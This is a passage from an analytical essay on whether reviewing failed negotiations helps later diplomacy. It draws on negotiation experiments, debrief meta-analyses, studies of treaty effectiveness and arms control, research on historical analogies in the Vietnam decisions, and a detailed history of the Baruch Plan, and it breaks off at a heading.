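People who have experienced a failed negotiation bring feelings as well as information to the next one. In *Distributive spirals*, O'Connor and Arnold (2001) ran three studies comparing negotiators who had reached an impasse with others who had reached agreement. Those who had reached an impasse thought they had performed badly, felt worse, and formed a lower opinion of their counterpart and of the process. They were less willing to work with the same person again, planned to share less information and cooperate less in future, and lost faith in negotiation as a way to manage conflict. Negotiators who were confident in their ability escaped some of these effects.

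Negotiators may not act on these plans and attitudes. O'Connor and Arnold followed up in 2005 with a paper, written with Ethan Burris, on negotiators' bargaining histories and later performance. Schweinsberg and colleagues cite both papers for the claim that an impasse can damage relationships, reputations and later chances to create value. The plans alone would be a problem for diplomacy, because parties that hide their priorities have more trouble finding trades that suit both sides.

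In *The pernicious role of asymmetric history in negotiations*, Dezső, Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) observed actual bargaining after an unfair result. They ran two experiments at a university in Budapest with 392 people, nearly all students. Anonymous partners each answered ten trivia questions and earned money for a joint pot, about $0.45 for each correct answer in the first experiment. In some pairs, the partners shared this pot equally. In the others, the whole pot went to the person with more correct answers, or to a randomly chosen partner if they tied. The researchers chose the questions so that winning would depend largely on luck. All pairs then took a second quiz and had to negotiate over the new pot.

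In this minimal negotiation, each person submitted a demand without seeing the other's. If the two demands came to more than the pot, they had one more try. If that failed, they lost 20% of the money and a random draw divided the rest. Negotiations ended in impasse 7.7% of the time when the partners had shared the first pot equally, and 27.7% of the time when one partner had taken everything. The rate was 8.6% when a loser from the first stage met someone who had won against another person. Losers seem to have wanted compensation from the person who had gained at their expense, and to have behaved normally with anyone else.

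In the pairs with a shared unequal history that needed a second try, the losers asked for an average of 55% of the pot and the winners for 47%. Together, these demands came to only 102% of the pot, so a small concession would have saved many of the deals. But 41% of the losers repeated their first demand exactly, compared with 14% of the winners. In a later experiment, reported in *Self-serving invocations of shared and asymmetric history in negotiations*, Dezső and Loewenstein again found fewer settlements when the two sides shared an unequal past, and that the earlier loser believed compensation was due.

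Rea (2015), in *Conflicting Histories Harm Negotiations, Researchers Say*, Carnegie Mellon University's report on the first study, accurately states that pairs with an unequal history reached an impasse "approximately three times more often", but more than 70% of them still made a deal. Nobody had failed at a negotiation in the first stage, because the experimenters imposed the unequal split. The study is therefore better evidence about grievances than about failed talks, though the two often occur together in diplomacy. Khrushchev's colleagues felt cheated over their three inspections and blamed the Americans, whereas the participants who lost out in Budapest could blame only the rules. Deliberate unfairness might well produce a stronger reaction, although governments also have more reason than students to set aside a grievance.

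The low figure for new partners may not apply when a government replaces its envoy after a bad round. In the experiment, the new partner replaced the party that had gained, but a new ambassador still represents the government that gained last time. It is unknown whether the other side would treat the ambassador as a new partner.

Dezső and colleagues also describe a 1993 experiment by Colin Camerer and George Loewenstein that suggests reviewing a past negotiation could make the next one harder. Buyers and sellers negotiated a sale without knowing each other's limits, and every pair reached a deal. The researchers then revealed the limits and had the same pairs negotiate the same sale again. This time a significant proportion reached an impasse, apparently because those who had done worse wanted to make up for it and those who had done better saw no reason to compensate them. This explanation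 is less secure than in the later work because the experiment did not vary the history between groups. Still, a good review tries to discover this kind of information. An official who learns from the archives that the other side would have conceded much more can better estimate its limits but may also hold a grudge.

### Skills and regrets

Thompson (1990) found in *The Influence of Experience on Negotiation Performance* that as people moved from one negotiation to another, they got better at trading concessions across issues but remained poor at noticing when both sides wanted the same thing.

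Suppose North cares most about the number of inspections, while South cares most about which rooms the inspectors enter. With practice, their negotiators would probably learn to trade more inspections for access to fewer rooms. Suppose also that both would prefer 48 hours' notice of inspections, but each assumes the other wants something else. They might argue for days and settle on 24 hours, which neither wants. Judging by Thompson's evidence, experience does little to prevent this kind of mistake.

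People improved only if their earlier tasks had contained opportunities to trade, so negotiators may learn very little from years of haggling over a single number. Those who improved most judged the other side's interests more accurately and aimed higher. Whether they already knew the other party made no difference. This is consistent with the Budapest results, where familiarity did no harm when the partners had shared the first pot equally.

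How people think about a past negotiation also matters. According to *Should You Dwell on Past Negotiation Outcomes?*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, regret can be so painful that many people avoid thinking about past negotiations at all. In *Counterfactual structure and learning from experience in negotiations*, Kray, Galinsky and Markman (2009) asked MBA students to write down three things that would have improved their previous negotiation. Some had to begin each thought with "If only I had", and others with "If only I had not".

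In the first experiment, 92 pairs, each with one student from each group, then negotiated an employment contract with eight issues. Students who had listed things they should have done earned an average of 6,254 points, and their opponents earned 5,609 (p = 0.02). A class that negotiated at a different time and had done neither exercise averaged 5,817. The "If only I had" students scored significantly higher than that class, while their opponents scored about the same as it.

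Since this was a gain over an opponent, it is weak evidence that two delegations would both benefit. The second experiment is more relevant because both members of each pair did the same exercise, and the outcome measured was whether they reached any deal. They negotiated the sale of a business for which the buyer could pay at most $500,000 and the seller had to get at least $580,000, so no price could satisfy both. But the seller wanted money for a long trip around the world, and the buyer needed competent staff, so they could agree on a lower price and a job for the seller after the trip.

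Among the "If only I had" pairs, 49% found a deal of this kind, compared with 26% of the "If only I had not" pairs (p = 0.04). In a class that had done neither exercise, the figure was 37%, which was not significantly different from either group's. It is therefore unclear whether thinking about what they should have done helped the first group or dwelling on what they should have avoided hurt the second.

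Kray and colleagues suggest that thinking "if only I had" gives people an action to take next time, whereas thinking "if only I had not" only rules one out. Both thoughts often fit the same event. An American reviewer in 1963 could have written "if only Dean had not discussed numbers with Kuznetsov" or "if only Dean had given Kuznetsov our numbers in writing", and the second is advice the next envoy could act on.

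There is also evidence against encouraging such thoughts just before a negotiation. *Adding Versus Subtracting What Might Have Been* describes an experiment in which pairs prompted to think counterfactually before negotiating were less likely to reach agreements that combined both sides' interests. The researchers had expected this, because earlier work suggested that people in that frame of mind imagine things in a more structured way and are less likely to invent something new. Perhaps a delegation should finish its review well before it starts looking for new options, but that is a guess.

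### Debriefs in other professions

Soldiers, doctors and pilots routinely review their own performance, and researchers have far more evidence on this practice than on reviews of negotiations. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, combined 46 samples totaling 2,136 participants. On average, debriefs improved performance by about two-thirds of a standard deviation (d = 0.67). If scores follow a bell curve, a typical team that held a debrief would do better than about 75% of teams that did not. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli call this an improvement of about 25%, which seems to refer to the move from the 50th percentile to the 75th, not to a 25% increase in output.

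A session counted as a debrief only if it met four conditions. Participants had to work things out for themselves, and the main purpose had to be improvement, with no threat of punishment. They also had to discuss specific events and draw on more than one source of information. Performance appraisals and private diaries did not qualify. A foreign ministry's inquiry into a failed conference might not qualify either, if the officials questioned expect their answers to affect their next posting.

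Keiser and Arthur's later meta-analysis (2021) covered 61 studies with 915 teams and 3,499 individuals and found a larger average effect, d = 0.79, but it counted a wider set of outcomes. According to QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary for American child welfare agencies, these included satisfaction and confidence as well as knowledge, teamwork and task performance. Satisfaction with a debrief does not necessarily mean that people learned from it.

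Most of this research comes from the military and health care, and most of the rigorous studies took place in training. QIC-WD lists tasks such as simulated resuscitation of newborn babies, soldiers' navigation exercises and the daily output of factory teams. The closest to diplomacy was perhaps an exercise in which health professions students talked to patients about subjects such as domestic violence and suicidal thoughts. The Australian Catholic University (ACU) notes in an evidence summary that the first meta-analysis combined studies of varying quality whose results differed a good deal. The average may therefore be a poor guide to a new setting.

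Diplomacy differs greatly from resuscitation. A resuscitation team can see within minutes whether its actions worked and can practise the same procedure again the next day. The patient is not trying to hide anything from the team or adapting to its improvements. A delegation may wait years for another round, and the other side will probably have held its own review by then.

Some practical findings could still carry over. QIC-WD reports that debriefs work particularly well when they use an objective record, such as a video or documents, because participants then don't have to rely on memory. This supports keeping a full written record of private conversations, which the Americans lacked for Dean's talk with Kuznetsov. QIC-WD also reports that teams do better when they lead their own discussion, and that a strict format matters little. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli thought a facilitator and a clear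 structure might help, so it is unclear how formal a review should be.

### From the laboratory to a delegation

The most important difference between the case-comparison experiments and a review of failed talks is that both training cases in the experiments showed people solving their problem. The exercise that followed gave participants a chance to use the same solution. Loewenstein and colleagues showed that comparison helps people recognise and reuse an answer, but somebody who compares the Baruch Plan with the test-ban talks of early 1963 has two failures and no answer to reuse. The comparison might still reveal a shared obstacle, such as a fear that inspectors would act as spies, but it would not by itself show how to overcome that obstacle. A safer use of the experiments would be to pair each failure with a later agreement that overcame a similar obstacle, and ask what the successful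 negotiators did differently.

The exercises also guarantee that a deal is possible, which diplomats cannot assume. When experimenters score people on whether they find a contingent contract, they have designed the exercise to allow one. Schweinsberg and colleagues criticise exercises with a wide range of terms that both sides would accept, and the employment exercise in Kray and colleagues' first experiment appears to be one of these. In another, two companies share $18 million of value if they agree, but if they don't, the seller loses six months and the buyer loses $12.5 million. A professor who expects a deal is often in the room too. Training that improves deals under these conditions may do little for talks in which the range is narrow or empty.

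The stakes were also low. In the first Budapest experiment, a pair could divide at most about $9, if both had answered all ten questions correctly. People negotiating a treaty might take more care, or they might cling harder to a grievance. In nearly all of these studies, the participants were students or managers, and none of them had to defend the result to a cabinet, an army and a legislature.

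Psychologists have tested weak versions of these last objections. *Determinants of Compromising Behavior in Negotiation* (Druckman, 1993) compared more than 70 bargaining experiments from a 25-year period. How much people compromised depended only weakly on whether they represented a group or themselves, and on whether the issues were large or small. It depended much more on how they had prepared, for example by planning strategy or studying the issues. On this evidence, the lack of a home government and serious stakes might matter less than it first seems.

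But the groups that people represented in these experiments had little in common with the US Senate, and no classroom exercise gives anyone the power that the Joint Chiefs had over the test ban. Sessions usually lasted no more than two hours, including the briefing and the questions afterwards. Druckman also found stronger effects in a simulation that combined several of these conditions than in experiments that changed one at a time, and diplomacy combines nearly all of them.

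Contingent contracts are harder to use between governments. If North and South disagree about whether a new monitoring device will work, they might agree to four visits a year if it passes a trial and nine if it fails. This would require both to trust the trial and neither to be able to rig it. Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge that such deals may require more trust and monitoring than ordinary trade-offs. Some of their trainees also refused such deals on principle, telling them "I would never bet on something as significant as this". A minister could easily feel the same about national security. After the trial, one side will also have lost the bet, and the Budapest results suggest that it may want compensation at the next round.

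The time scale is also different. The business students did their reading and applied it within the same training course. Loewenstein and colleagues cite evidence from other fields that the benefits of intensive comparison last at least some months, but an American diplomat may leave a post before the next round of talks begins.

Diplomatic academies could test much of this on their own trainees. Half might compare two failed negotiations while the other half analysed the same two separately. All of them would then negotiate an inspection agreement that needed approval from a panel playing the home government. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 40% versus 22%, the academies would need about 100 negotiations in each group, or about 400 trainees negotiating one against one. Few foreign ministries train that many people in a year, so several would probably have to pool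 their courses.

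## Evidence from samples of treaties and from policymakers' use of history

States have signed more than 250,000 treaties, which gives researchers far more agreements to study than a diplomatic academy could simulate. They have examined which treaties achieve their aims and why some weapons bans last, but this work offers little help to a delegation deciding whether to review an earlier failure. Studies of single decisions are more relevant, because scholars can examine what lessons leaders drew from the past and whether those lessons changed what they did.

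### Whether treaties achieve their aims

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the widest survey. According to Hoffman's summary for Democracy Without Borders, the team searched 11 databases and found 24,096 records. They kept 224 studies that had measured the effects of treaties among more than two countries. Mathieu Poirier, a co-author, says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 of these gave enough detail to combine statistically, and that the analysis covered 53 treaties.

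Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The team found no significant effect in the intended direction for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security, and some of these may have done harm. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a brief for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman report that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade with less. They suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit because they face little penalty for breaking them.

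Among treaties outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design feature that seemed to help. The team defined enforcement as the power of a court, committee or other authority to impose a specific penalty, such as a financial sanction or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results. The team's published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had already listed comparisons by enforcement and by number of parties, so the team probably did not pick them because the results looked interesting.

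Treaties from smaller forums did better, especially those with fewer than about five countries, perhaps because large consensus talks weaken the text. But treaties from the World Trade Organization, which has more than 160 members, also did well, so the subject may matter more than the number of countries. Effects were largest when researchers measured them from signature, much smaller when measured from ratification, and absent when measured from entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think the contacts and publicity around a negotiation may change behaviour more than the law does. Alternatively, governments may change their policies first and sign once they are ready.

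The method has some serious weaknesses. To compare outcomes as different as child labour and trade flows, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. This mixes the size of an effect with the precision of the study. A study that finds a 2% fall in emissions with a standard error of 1% has a Z of 2. A study with a hundred times as much data might find a 0.2% fall with a standard error of 0.1%, which also gives a Z of 2, even though the treaty in the first study cut emissions by ten times as much. An average that is not significant also does not prove that treaties had no effect. Poirier and Hoffman write that many treaties "have either not worked or have been insufficiently studied", which is a weaker claim than the paper's title.

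States also choose which treaties to join and on what terms. *Causal Inference, International Law, and Maritime Disputes* raises this objection to Mitchell and Owsiak's similar study of the UN law of the sea convention. Of the convention's 164 parties, only 47 had declared that they accepted a particular court or form of arbitration for compulsory settlement of disputes. Those 47 may have been easier to settle with anyway, although Mitchell and Owsiak tried to allow for this. The same doubt applies to the finding on enforcement. If governments accept penalties mainly when they already intend to comply, treaties with penalty clauses would work better even if the penalties had no effect.

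The survey is less useful for AI talks between Washington and Beijing because it left out treaties between two countries, including nearly all the US–Soviet agreements that AI negotiators usually cite.

### How much oversight states accept

In April 2026 about 60 researchers and students met for two days at the Alva Myrdal Centre, a nuclear disarmament institute at Uppsala University, to work with a database of arms control agreements. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, was one product of the meeting. Despite its title, it covers 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021.

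They sorted the agreements into four levels of oversight. At the highest, "verified compliance", an independent body has rights of access and can confirm what states report. At the next, states report on themselves and nobody checks. Below that, parties can raise concerns with each other but have no binding procedure. The lowest level has no oversight and is the largest group, with nearly 40% of the agreements, or about 50. States concluded 17 verified-compliance agreements in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, the US–Russian New START treaty, expired in February 2026 with no successor.

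Some of this depends on the coding. Wan and colleagues place the SALT and INF treaties in the great period of independent inspection, but under SALT each side relied on its own satellites, and under INF American and Soviet inspectors checked each other. The zero for the 2000s is also odd, since the 2006 treaty that made Central Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone requires its members to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Perhaps the coders credited those inspections to older agreements. A count of new agreements with independent inspection is also hard to interpret without the total number of arms control agreements in each decade. If states concluded few arms control agreements in the 2000s, they may have lost interest in agreements generally rather than in verification.

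Wan and colleagues call the lack of oversight a fragile political choice. That is probably right for weapons that a state can build in secret, but for other weapons the parties may not have needed a verification clause. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Center for a New American Security, 2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth note that the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty had no verification provision. They suggest that governments may have assumed they could watch each other build battleships.

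A later analysis from the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) offers a finer measure. It scores 31 agreements on how many kinds of inspection they allow, how deep the inspectors' access goes, who does the inspecting, and whether inspections are automatic or must be requested. These scores let researchers at least distinguish a treaty that allows one escorted visit from one that stations inspectors at a factory gate.

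### Bans that held and bans that failed

Scharre and Lamberth compared arms control attempts from antiquity to the present, first for CNAS and then in a journal article, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*. They count a measure as successful if it restrained what states built, deployed or used, even if some states violated it.

| Restriction | What happened | Their explanation |
|---|---|---|
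| Poison gas fired in projectiles (1899) | Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915 | The text overlooked another way to deliver gas |
| Bombing of "undefended" cities (1907) | Failed | Delegates expected air defences to work better than they did |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships (1930, 1936) | Collapsed in war | A submarine that surfaced to give warning exposed itself to attack |
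| Use of poison gas (1925) | Largely held on the battlefield in the Second World War | Each side feared retaliation in kind |
| Intermediate-range missiles (1987) | Held during the Cold War, later collapsed | Only two states had to agree |
| Lasers designed to blind (1995) | Has held so far | The ban covers a purpose and still allows lasers that dazzle |

They infer from such cases that arms control needs to be both desirable and feasible. It is desirable when states think a weapon's horrors or dangers outweigh its military value, and when they fear that others would retaliate in kind. It is feasible when the rule is clear, armed forces can obey it, each side can tell whether the other is obeying, and few states need to agree. Complete bans have usually done better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. The 1940 air war shows how a rule can fail by accident. Britain and Germany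 at first held back from bombing each other's cities, until German aircraft strayed off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the Blitz followed.

Lamberth and Scharre also conclude that whether an agreement is legally binding has little or no bearing on its success. This seems to contradict Hoffman and colleagues, who found that penalties matter, but the two findings may describe similar things, since retaliation can penalize a violator without a court, as when an army uses gas and is gassed in return. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that one side's violation of the laws of war almost always led to violations by the other. Human rights treaties lack this threat because a government that mistreats its own citizens rarely expects other states to retaliate by mistreating their own. That may also be why oversight appears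 useless in the survey. Detecting a violation helps only if someone will respond, and the survey's average combines fields where states will respond with fields where they won't.

The conditions are plausible, but Scharre and Lamberth drew them from the same cases they use them to explain. They attribute the success of complicated treaties to having only two parties or applying only in peacetime, and the success of a ban on a useful weapon, such as gas, to the weapon's horror. With this many conditions, a reader could account for nearly any outcome. A better test would be to use the conditions to rate current proposals, such as a ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions, and check the ratings in twenty years.

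### What a sample of treaties leaves out

Only one of the 44 rows in Scharre and Lamberth's summary table is devoted to a ban that never took effect, the proposals to abolish submarines in 1899 and 1921–22. The Baruch Plan does not appear. Scharre and Lamberth acknowledge in their article that the great powers met more than 15 times between 1868 and 1938 to discuss arms control, and the CNAS report adds that not all these efforts reached agreement. However, there is little to record in a table about a meeting that produced no text.

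Researchers therefore cannot learn from treaties alone whether reviews help. Suppose a researcher collects 60 treaties and finds that in 40 cases the negotiators had first reviewed an earlier failure. Two different histories, each with 300 negotiations, could have produced those 60 treaties.

| | Negotiations with a review | Agreements | Negotiations without a review | Agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
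| Reviews make no difference | 200 | 40 (20%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Reviews seem to help a great deal | 80 | 40 (50%) | 220 | 20 (9%) |

The researcher sees the same 60 treaties either way. To tell the histories apart, she needs the 240 negotiations that failed.

The talks missing from samples of treaties probably also differ from the ones that produced texts. Lamberth and Scharre cite Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare largely because inspectors who can confirm compliance may also learn secrets, a problem already seen in the test-ban talks. Where inspectors would learn too much, governments may never draft a treaty. A sample of treaties therefore over-represents weapons for which inspection was tolerable or unnecessary, and AI data centres may not belong in that group.

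Evidence on treaty design has a similar problem. States that expect little cooperation tend to write weak agreements, so when a weak agreement fails, the cause may be poor relations rather than the text. Governments presumably also choose when to review past negotiations. A new president who wants a deal might order a study of the last attempt, and the study would then get credit for progress that came from the president's enthusiasm. Or ministries might review only their worst failures, and reviews would look useless because the next round was always going to be hard.

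Even a complete list of talks would not show whether delegations studied earlier failures before they began, and nobody seems to have coded this. Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* comes closest to a list that includes failures. Its dataset covers every arms control agreement proposed since 1945, with dates of signature and entry into force where these exist, so researchers can separate proposals that nobody signed from treaties that stalled after signature. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data* project is developing data on negotiations and implementation as well as agreements.

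A dataset that could answer the question would have one entry for each attempt at negotiation, starting when governments formally opened talks or tabled a proposal. For each attempt that followed an earlier failure on the same subject, coders would record:

- whether a delegation reviewed the failure before the new talks, who did it, and what it recommended
- whether the recommendation appears in the negotiating instructions or the conduct of the talks
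- what else had changed since the failure that could explain the result
- how the new attempt ended, including failed ratification and non-compliance

One team should code the reviews without knowing how the talks ended, because anyone who knows that a treaty followed will judge the memo that preceded it to be wise. The third item also needs to cover some domestic politics. Another analysis of the same 128 agreements, published by the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) in June, concludes that domestic politics is the binding constraint, and that the data cannot show who at home will turn commitments into rules.

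The main obstacle is the small number of cases. If reviews raised the share of successful second attempts from 30% to 50%, which would be a very large effect, researchers would need about 93 attempts with a review and 93 without to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Arms control has too few cases, so they would have to add trade, climate, fisheries and health. They would still have to separate the effect of reviews from the effect of whatever led governments to hold them. It might help to compare delegations that happen to keep a member from the failed round with those that lose theirs to a routine transfer, because that difference has little to do with how badly either government wants a deal.

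### Munich, Korea and Dien Bien Phu

In July 1965 President Johnson decided to send large ground forces to South Vietnam. In *Analogies at War* (1992), Yuen Foong Khong used declassified records and interviews with former officials to study how historical comparisons shaped that decision and the bombing campaign that preceded it. He argues that analogies help policymakers define a situation, assess the stakes and decide what to do. They also help policymakers judge whether each option would succeed, whether it is morally right and what dangers it carries.

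Officials used Munich mostly to define the stakes. They reasoned that if the United States let South Vietnam fall, it would face a larger war later, as Britain and France had after 1938. Munich gave them little guidance on how to fight, so they turned to Korea, where American intervention in 1950 had saved the South but China had entered the war once American troops approached its border. Khong thinks Korea had the most influence because it explains both why Johnson intervened and why he avoided the heavier bombing and wider ground war that might have brought China in again.

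George Ball, the under secretary of state, preferred to compare Vietnam with France's war in Indochina, which the French had lost after the siege of Dien Bien Phu in 1954. He expected the Americans to lose too. In a long memorandum of October 1964, he also explained why Vietnam was not Korea. In Korea, unlike in Vietnam, the United States had a UN mandate, substantial help from allies and a stable government to defend, and the enemy had sent an army across a border. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, answered the French analogy in a June 1965 memorandum, arguing that France had been an unpopular colonial power with a divided public at home.

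Sceptics say that officials choose a policy first and then look for a precedent. Levy identified this as a central difficulty in research on learning, since the same prior beliefs can produce both the policy and the lesson, leaving the lesson with no effect of its own. Khong answers that officials used these analogies in private as well as in speeches, and that the Korean analogy predicts the particular form of intervention, whereas a general wish to contain communism predicts only that officials would intervene. The second answer is stronger, because officials also try to persuade each other in private, and a secret memo can be as rhetorical as a speech. But the case for Korea's influence isn't conclusive, because a president who had never heard of the Korean War might have worried about China anyway.

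Robert Jervis, in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), explains why officials would choose such different precedents. He argues that people learn most from events that they experienced firsthand, that happened early in their adult lives, or that had great consequences for them or their country, especially if they know few other cases. Dean Rusk, still secretary of state, had handled Asian affairs in the State Department during the Korean War, and Ball had worked as a lawyer for French clients in the 1950s. Both men had these experiences long before the decisions of 1965, which is some evidence that each believed his own analogy.

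Jervis calls the result overlearning. People remember what happened better than why it happened, so they attribute a success or failure to whatever policy came before it. They then apply the lesson to cases that share little with the original. A diplomat whose first conference ended in deadlock under a consensus rule might distrust consensus for the rest of her career, even in talks between two governments, where each has a veto under any rules.

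This research has its own selection problem. Scholars study Vietnam and Munich because they ended badly, and write fewer books about analogies that prevented mistakes. When the Cuban missile crisis began, Kennedy had been reading Barbara Tuchman's history of how Europe stumbled into war in 1914, and by his brother's account it made him more careful. It seems fair to conclude from Khong and Jervis that officials often choose analogies for poor reasons, but it would be unwise to conclude that analogies usually mislead.

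### Using precedent anyway

The usual reply to these findings is that policymakers cannot avoid relying on precedent. They have little time and incomplete information, so they will compare a new situation with something they remember. If a ministry refused to review past negotiations, its delegates would still draw on the cases they happened to have lived through. The practical task is then to choose better cases and check them, for example by writing down how they differ from the present one, as Neustadt and May advise.

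Scharre and Lamberth think the closest precedent for military AI is the attempt to control industrial weapons around 1900, because in both periods states faced a general-purpose technology and could hope to restrict only particular uses. But they say the comparison fails on inspections, because a state that has passed one cannot quickly build a hidden fleet of submarines but could change the software in its weapons after the inspectors leave. A delegation that accepted the precedent would therefore still need a way to monitor software continuously, which no treaty of that era provides.

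Careful historical comparisons do not always influence policy. Ball set out the differences between Vietnam and Korea more thoroughly than most officials do, but he sent his memorandum only to Rusk, Bundy and McNamara, who disagreed with it. Johnson did not read it until February 1965, when American aircraft had already begun bombing the North.

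## Two failed attempts at weapons control: the Baruch Plan and the biological weapons protocol

Researchers who compare treaties cannot include the Baruch Plan because it never became a treaty. But historians have closely studied both the plan and the attempt to add inspections to the ban on biological weapons. That attempt collapsed in 2001. In both cases, historians know roughly who proposed what and when, but they still disagree about why the talks failed.

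### Inspection first or disarmament first

In December 1945 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to create a UN commission to study the control of atomic energy. Only the United States had the bomb. To prepare an American proposal, Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee led by his deputy Dean Acheson and by David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power authority. The committee consulted a group led by Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the resulting Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946 the most detailed American plan of the period.

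The consultants thought that inspectors alone could not keep atomic energy peaceful. They wanted a UN Atomic Development Authority to own the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every plant that could produce material for a bomb. Governments could still operate power stations under licence. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that none would hold them all if the system broke down. It would also do its own research, because the consultants feared that an agency that only policed others would know too little to recognise new threats (Summerscales, 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*). They wrongly assumed that chemists could "denature" uranium so that nobody could use it in a weapon.

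President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the report and changed it in four ways. States that broke the rules would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto that punishment. Private companies would do much of the mining and refining. The process would begin with an international survey of uranium resources, including the Soviet Union's, while the Americans kept their bombs until a late stage.

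Baruch presented the plan to the UN commission on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying existing ones within three months of the ban taking effect. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay. According to OSTI's *international control*, an American government history, Gromyko wanted states to consider how to check compliance only after the ban took effect.

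Each proposal put the greater early risk on the other side:

| | First step | Position if the other side then walked away |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch's order | Survey of uranium resources | The Americans would still have their bombs and would know where the Soviet uranium was |
| Gromyko's order | Destruction of all atomic bombs | The Soviet Union would have given up nothing and could keep building in secret |

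Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected to the order of steps in Baruch's plan. He wrote that the Russians had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium supplies, and that the plan would make them give up both before Washington decided whether to proceed.

An invented calculation shows when the order of steps matters. Suppose Soviet leaders valued a completed system of control at 10 points and expected to lose 5 if the Americans left after the survey. If the chance of completion was p, the expected value of starting was 10p − 5(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above one third. If the two sides had taken smaller steps in turn, and the Soviets stood to lose only 1 point from an early American exit, any chance above one in eleven would have been enough. But if Soviet leaders preferred having their own bomb to the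 completed system, the 10 becomes a negative number, and no order of steps could have persuaded them. A reviewer who blames the sequence therefore has to show that Stalin preferred the completed system to having his own bomb.

Neither side "budged an inch" for six months, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. At the end of December, ten states voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, but Carnegie Endowment (2005) places it in the UN commission. The commission fits better, because twelve states took part and the Council had only eleven members, while the commission had twelve. The plan could not go further without the Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The commission kept meeting until 1949 without breaking the deadlock.

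In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, years before most American officials expected. The United States had 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and more than 100 in 1949. By 1959 the two countries had more than 10,000 between them.

### Three explanations for the deadlock

Oppenheimer published one of the first reviews of the Baruch Plan's failure in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1948. He wrote that Soviet non-cooperation was "a most essential part of a true answer", but that Americans also had to ask why they had failed and what they could learn from it. He criticised Washington for relying on a UN forum with little diplomatic power instead of approaching Soviet leaders directly. He also thought American politicians had preached openness while guarding their own secrets.

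Plenty of other evidence shows that the Americans drafted and argued badly. Baruch made the veto the centre of his case, although Acheson, Wallace and the journalist Walter Lippmann all saw that it hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war whether or not the Security Council approved. Because Baruch had told the public that the veto was vital, he had little room to compromise on it. He had wanted the American plan to include general disarmament, and leaving it out let the Soviet Union propose it later.

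If such mistakes caused the failure, a better text should have had a chance. Summerscales writes that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the original Acheson–Lilienthal report. But under that report, too, the Americans would have handed over their bombs last, and the consultants had set no date for ending production. In its first detailed attack on the Baruch Plan, *Pravda* asked why the Americans should be free to keep making bombs for most of the process, an objection that would also have applied to the report.

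Another explanation is that Stalin had already decided to build a bomb. The historian David Holloway notes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that Stalin launched a crash programme in August 1945. Holloway thinks Stalin criticised the American plan, and offered a coherent alternative, to keep Washington from gaining politically from its nuclear monopoly. The documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, paid careful attention to the Soviet position, though not necessarily because they thought agreement was possible. Stalin also opposed letting foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union.

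This is probably the strongest of the three explanations, but it has gaps. A government can start a weapons programme partly to have something to trade, so the decision of August 1945 does not show that Stalin would have refused every offer. Gromyko gave the most direct testimony, saying forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, but Gromyko had himself helped to deadlock the negotiation. He added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either, which makes Stalin's refusal partly a response to the American position.

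American officials valued their atomic monopoly and expected it to last. With smaller armies after the war, they counted on the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe, and many thought it would help them get their way in other disputes. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to a car. A joke in Washington was that the Russians could not deliver an atomic bomb in a suitcase because they did not know how to make a suitcase. One war plan assumed that the United States would probably be the only atomic power until 1956. Officials who believed this had little reason to concede much in 1946. On 1 July, 17 days after Baruch's speech, the US military tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll.

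Historians disagree about how sincere the American offer was. Shane Maddock suggests that Baruch designed it as an obvious propaganda ploy, while others emphasize his vanity, his caution about Soviet cheating and his wish to protect private business. Zaidi and Dafoe think the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants were sincere, but that by mid-1946 the administration was negotiating only for propaganda. Nobody can know whether a president would have surrendered the last bombs, because the talks never came near that stage.

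### What Zaidi and Dafoe conclude

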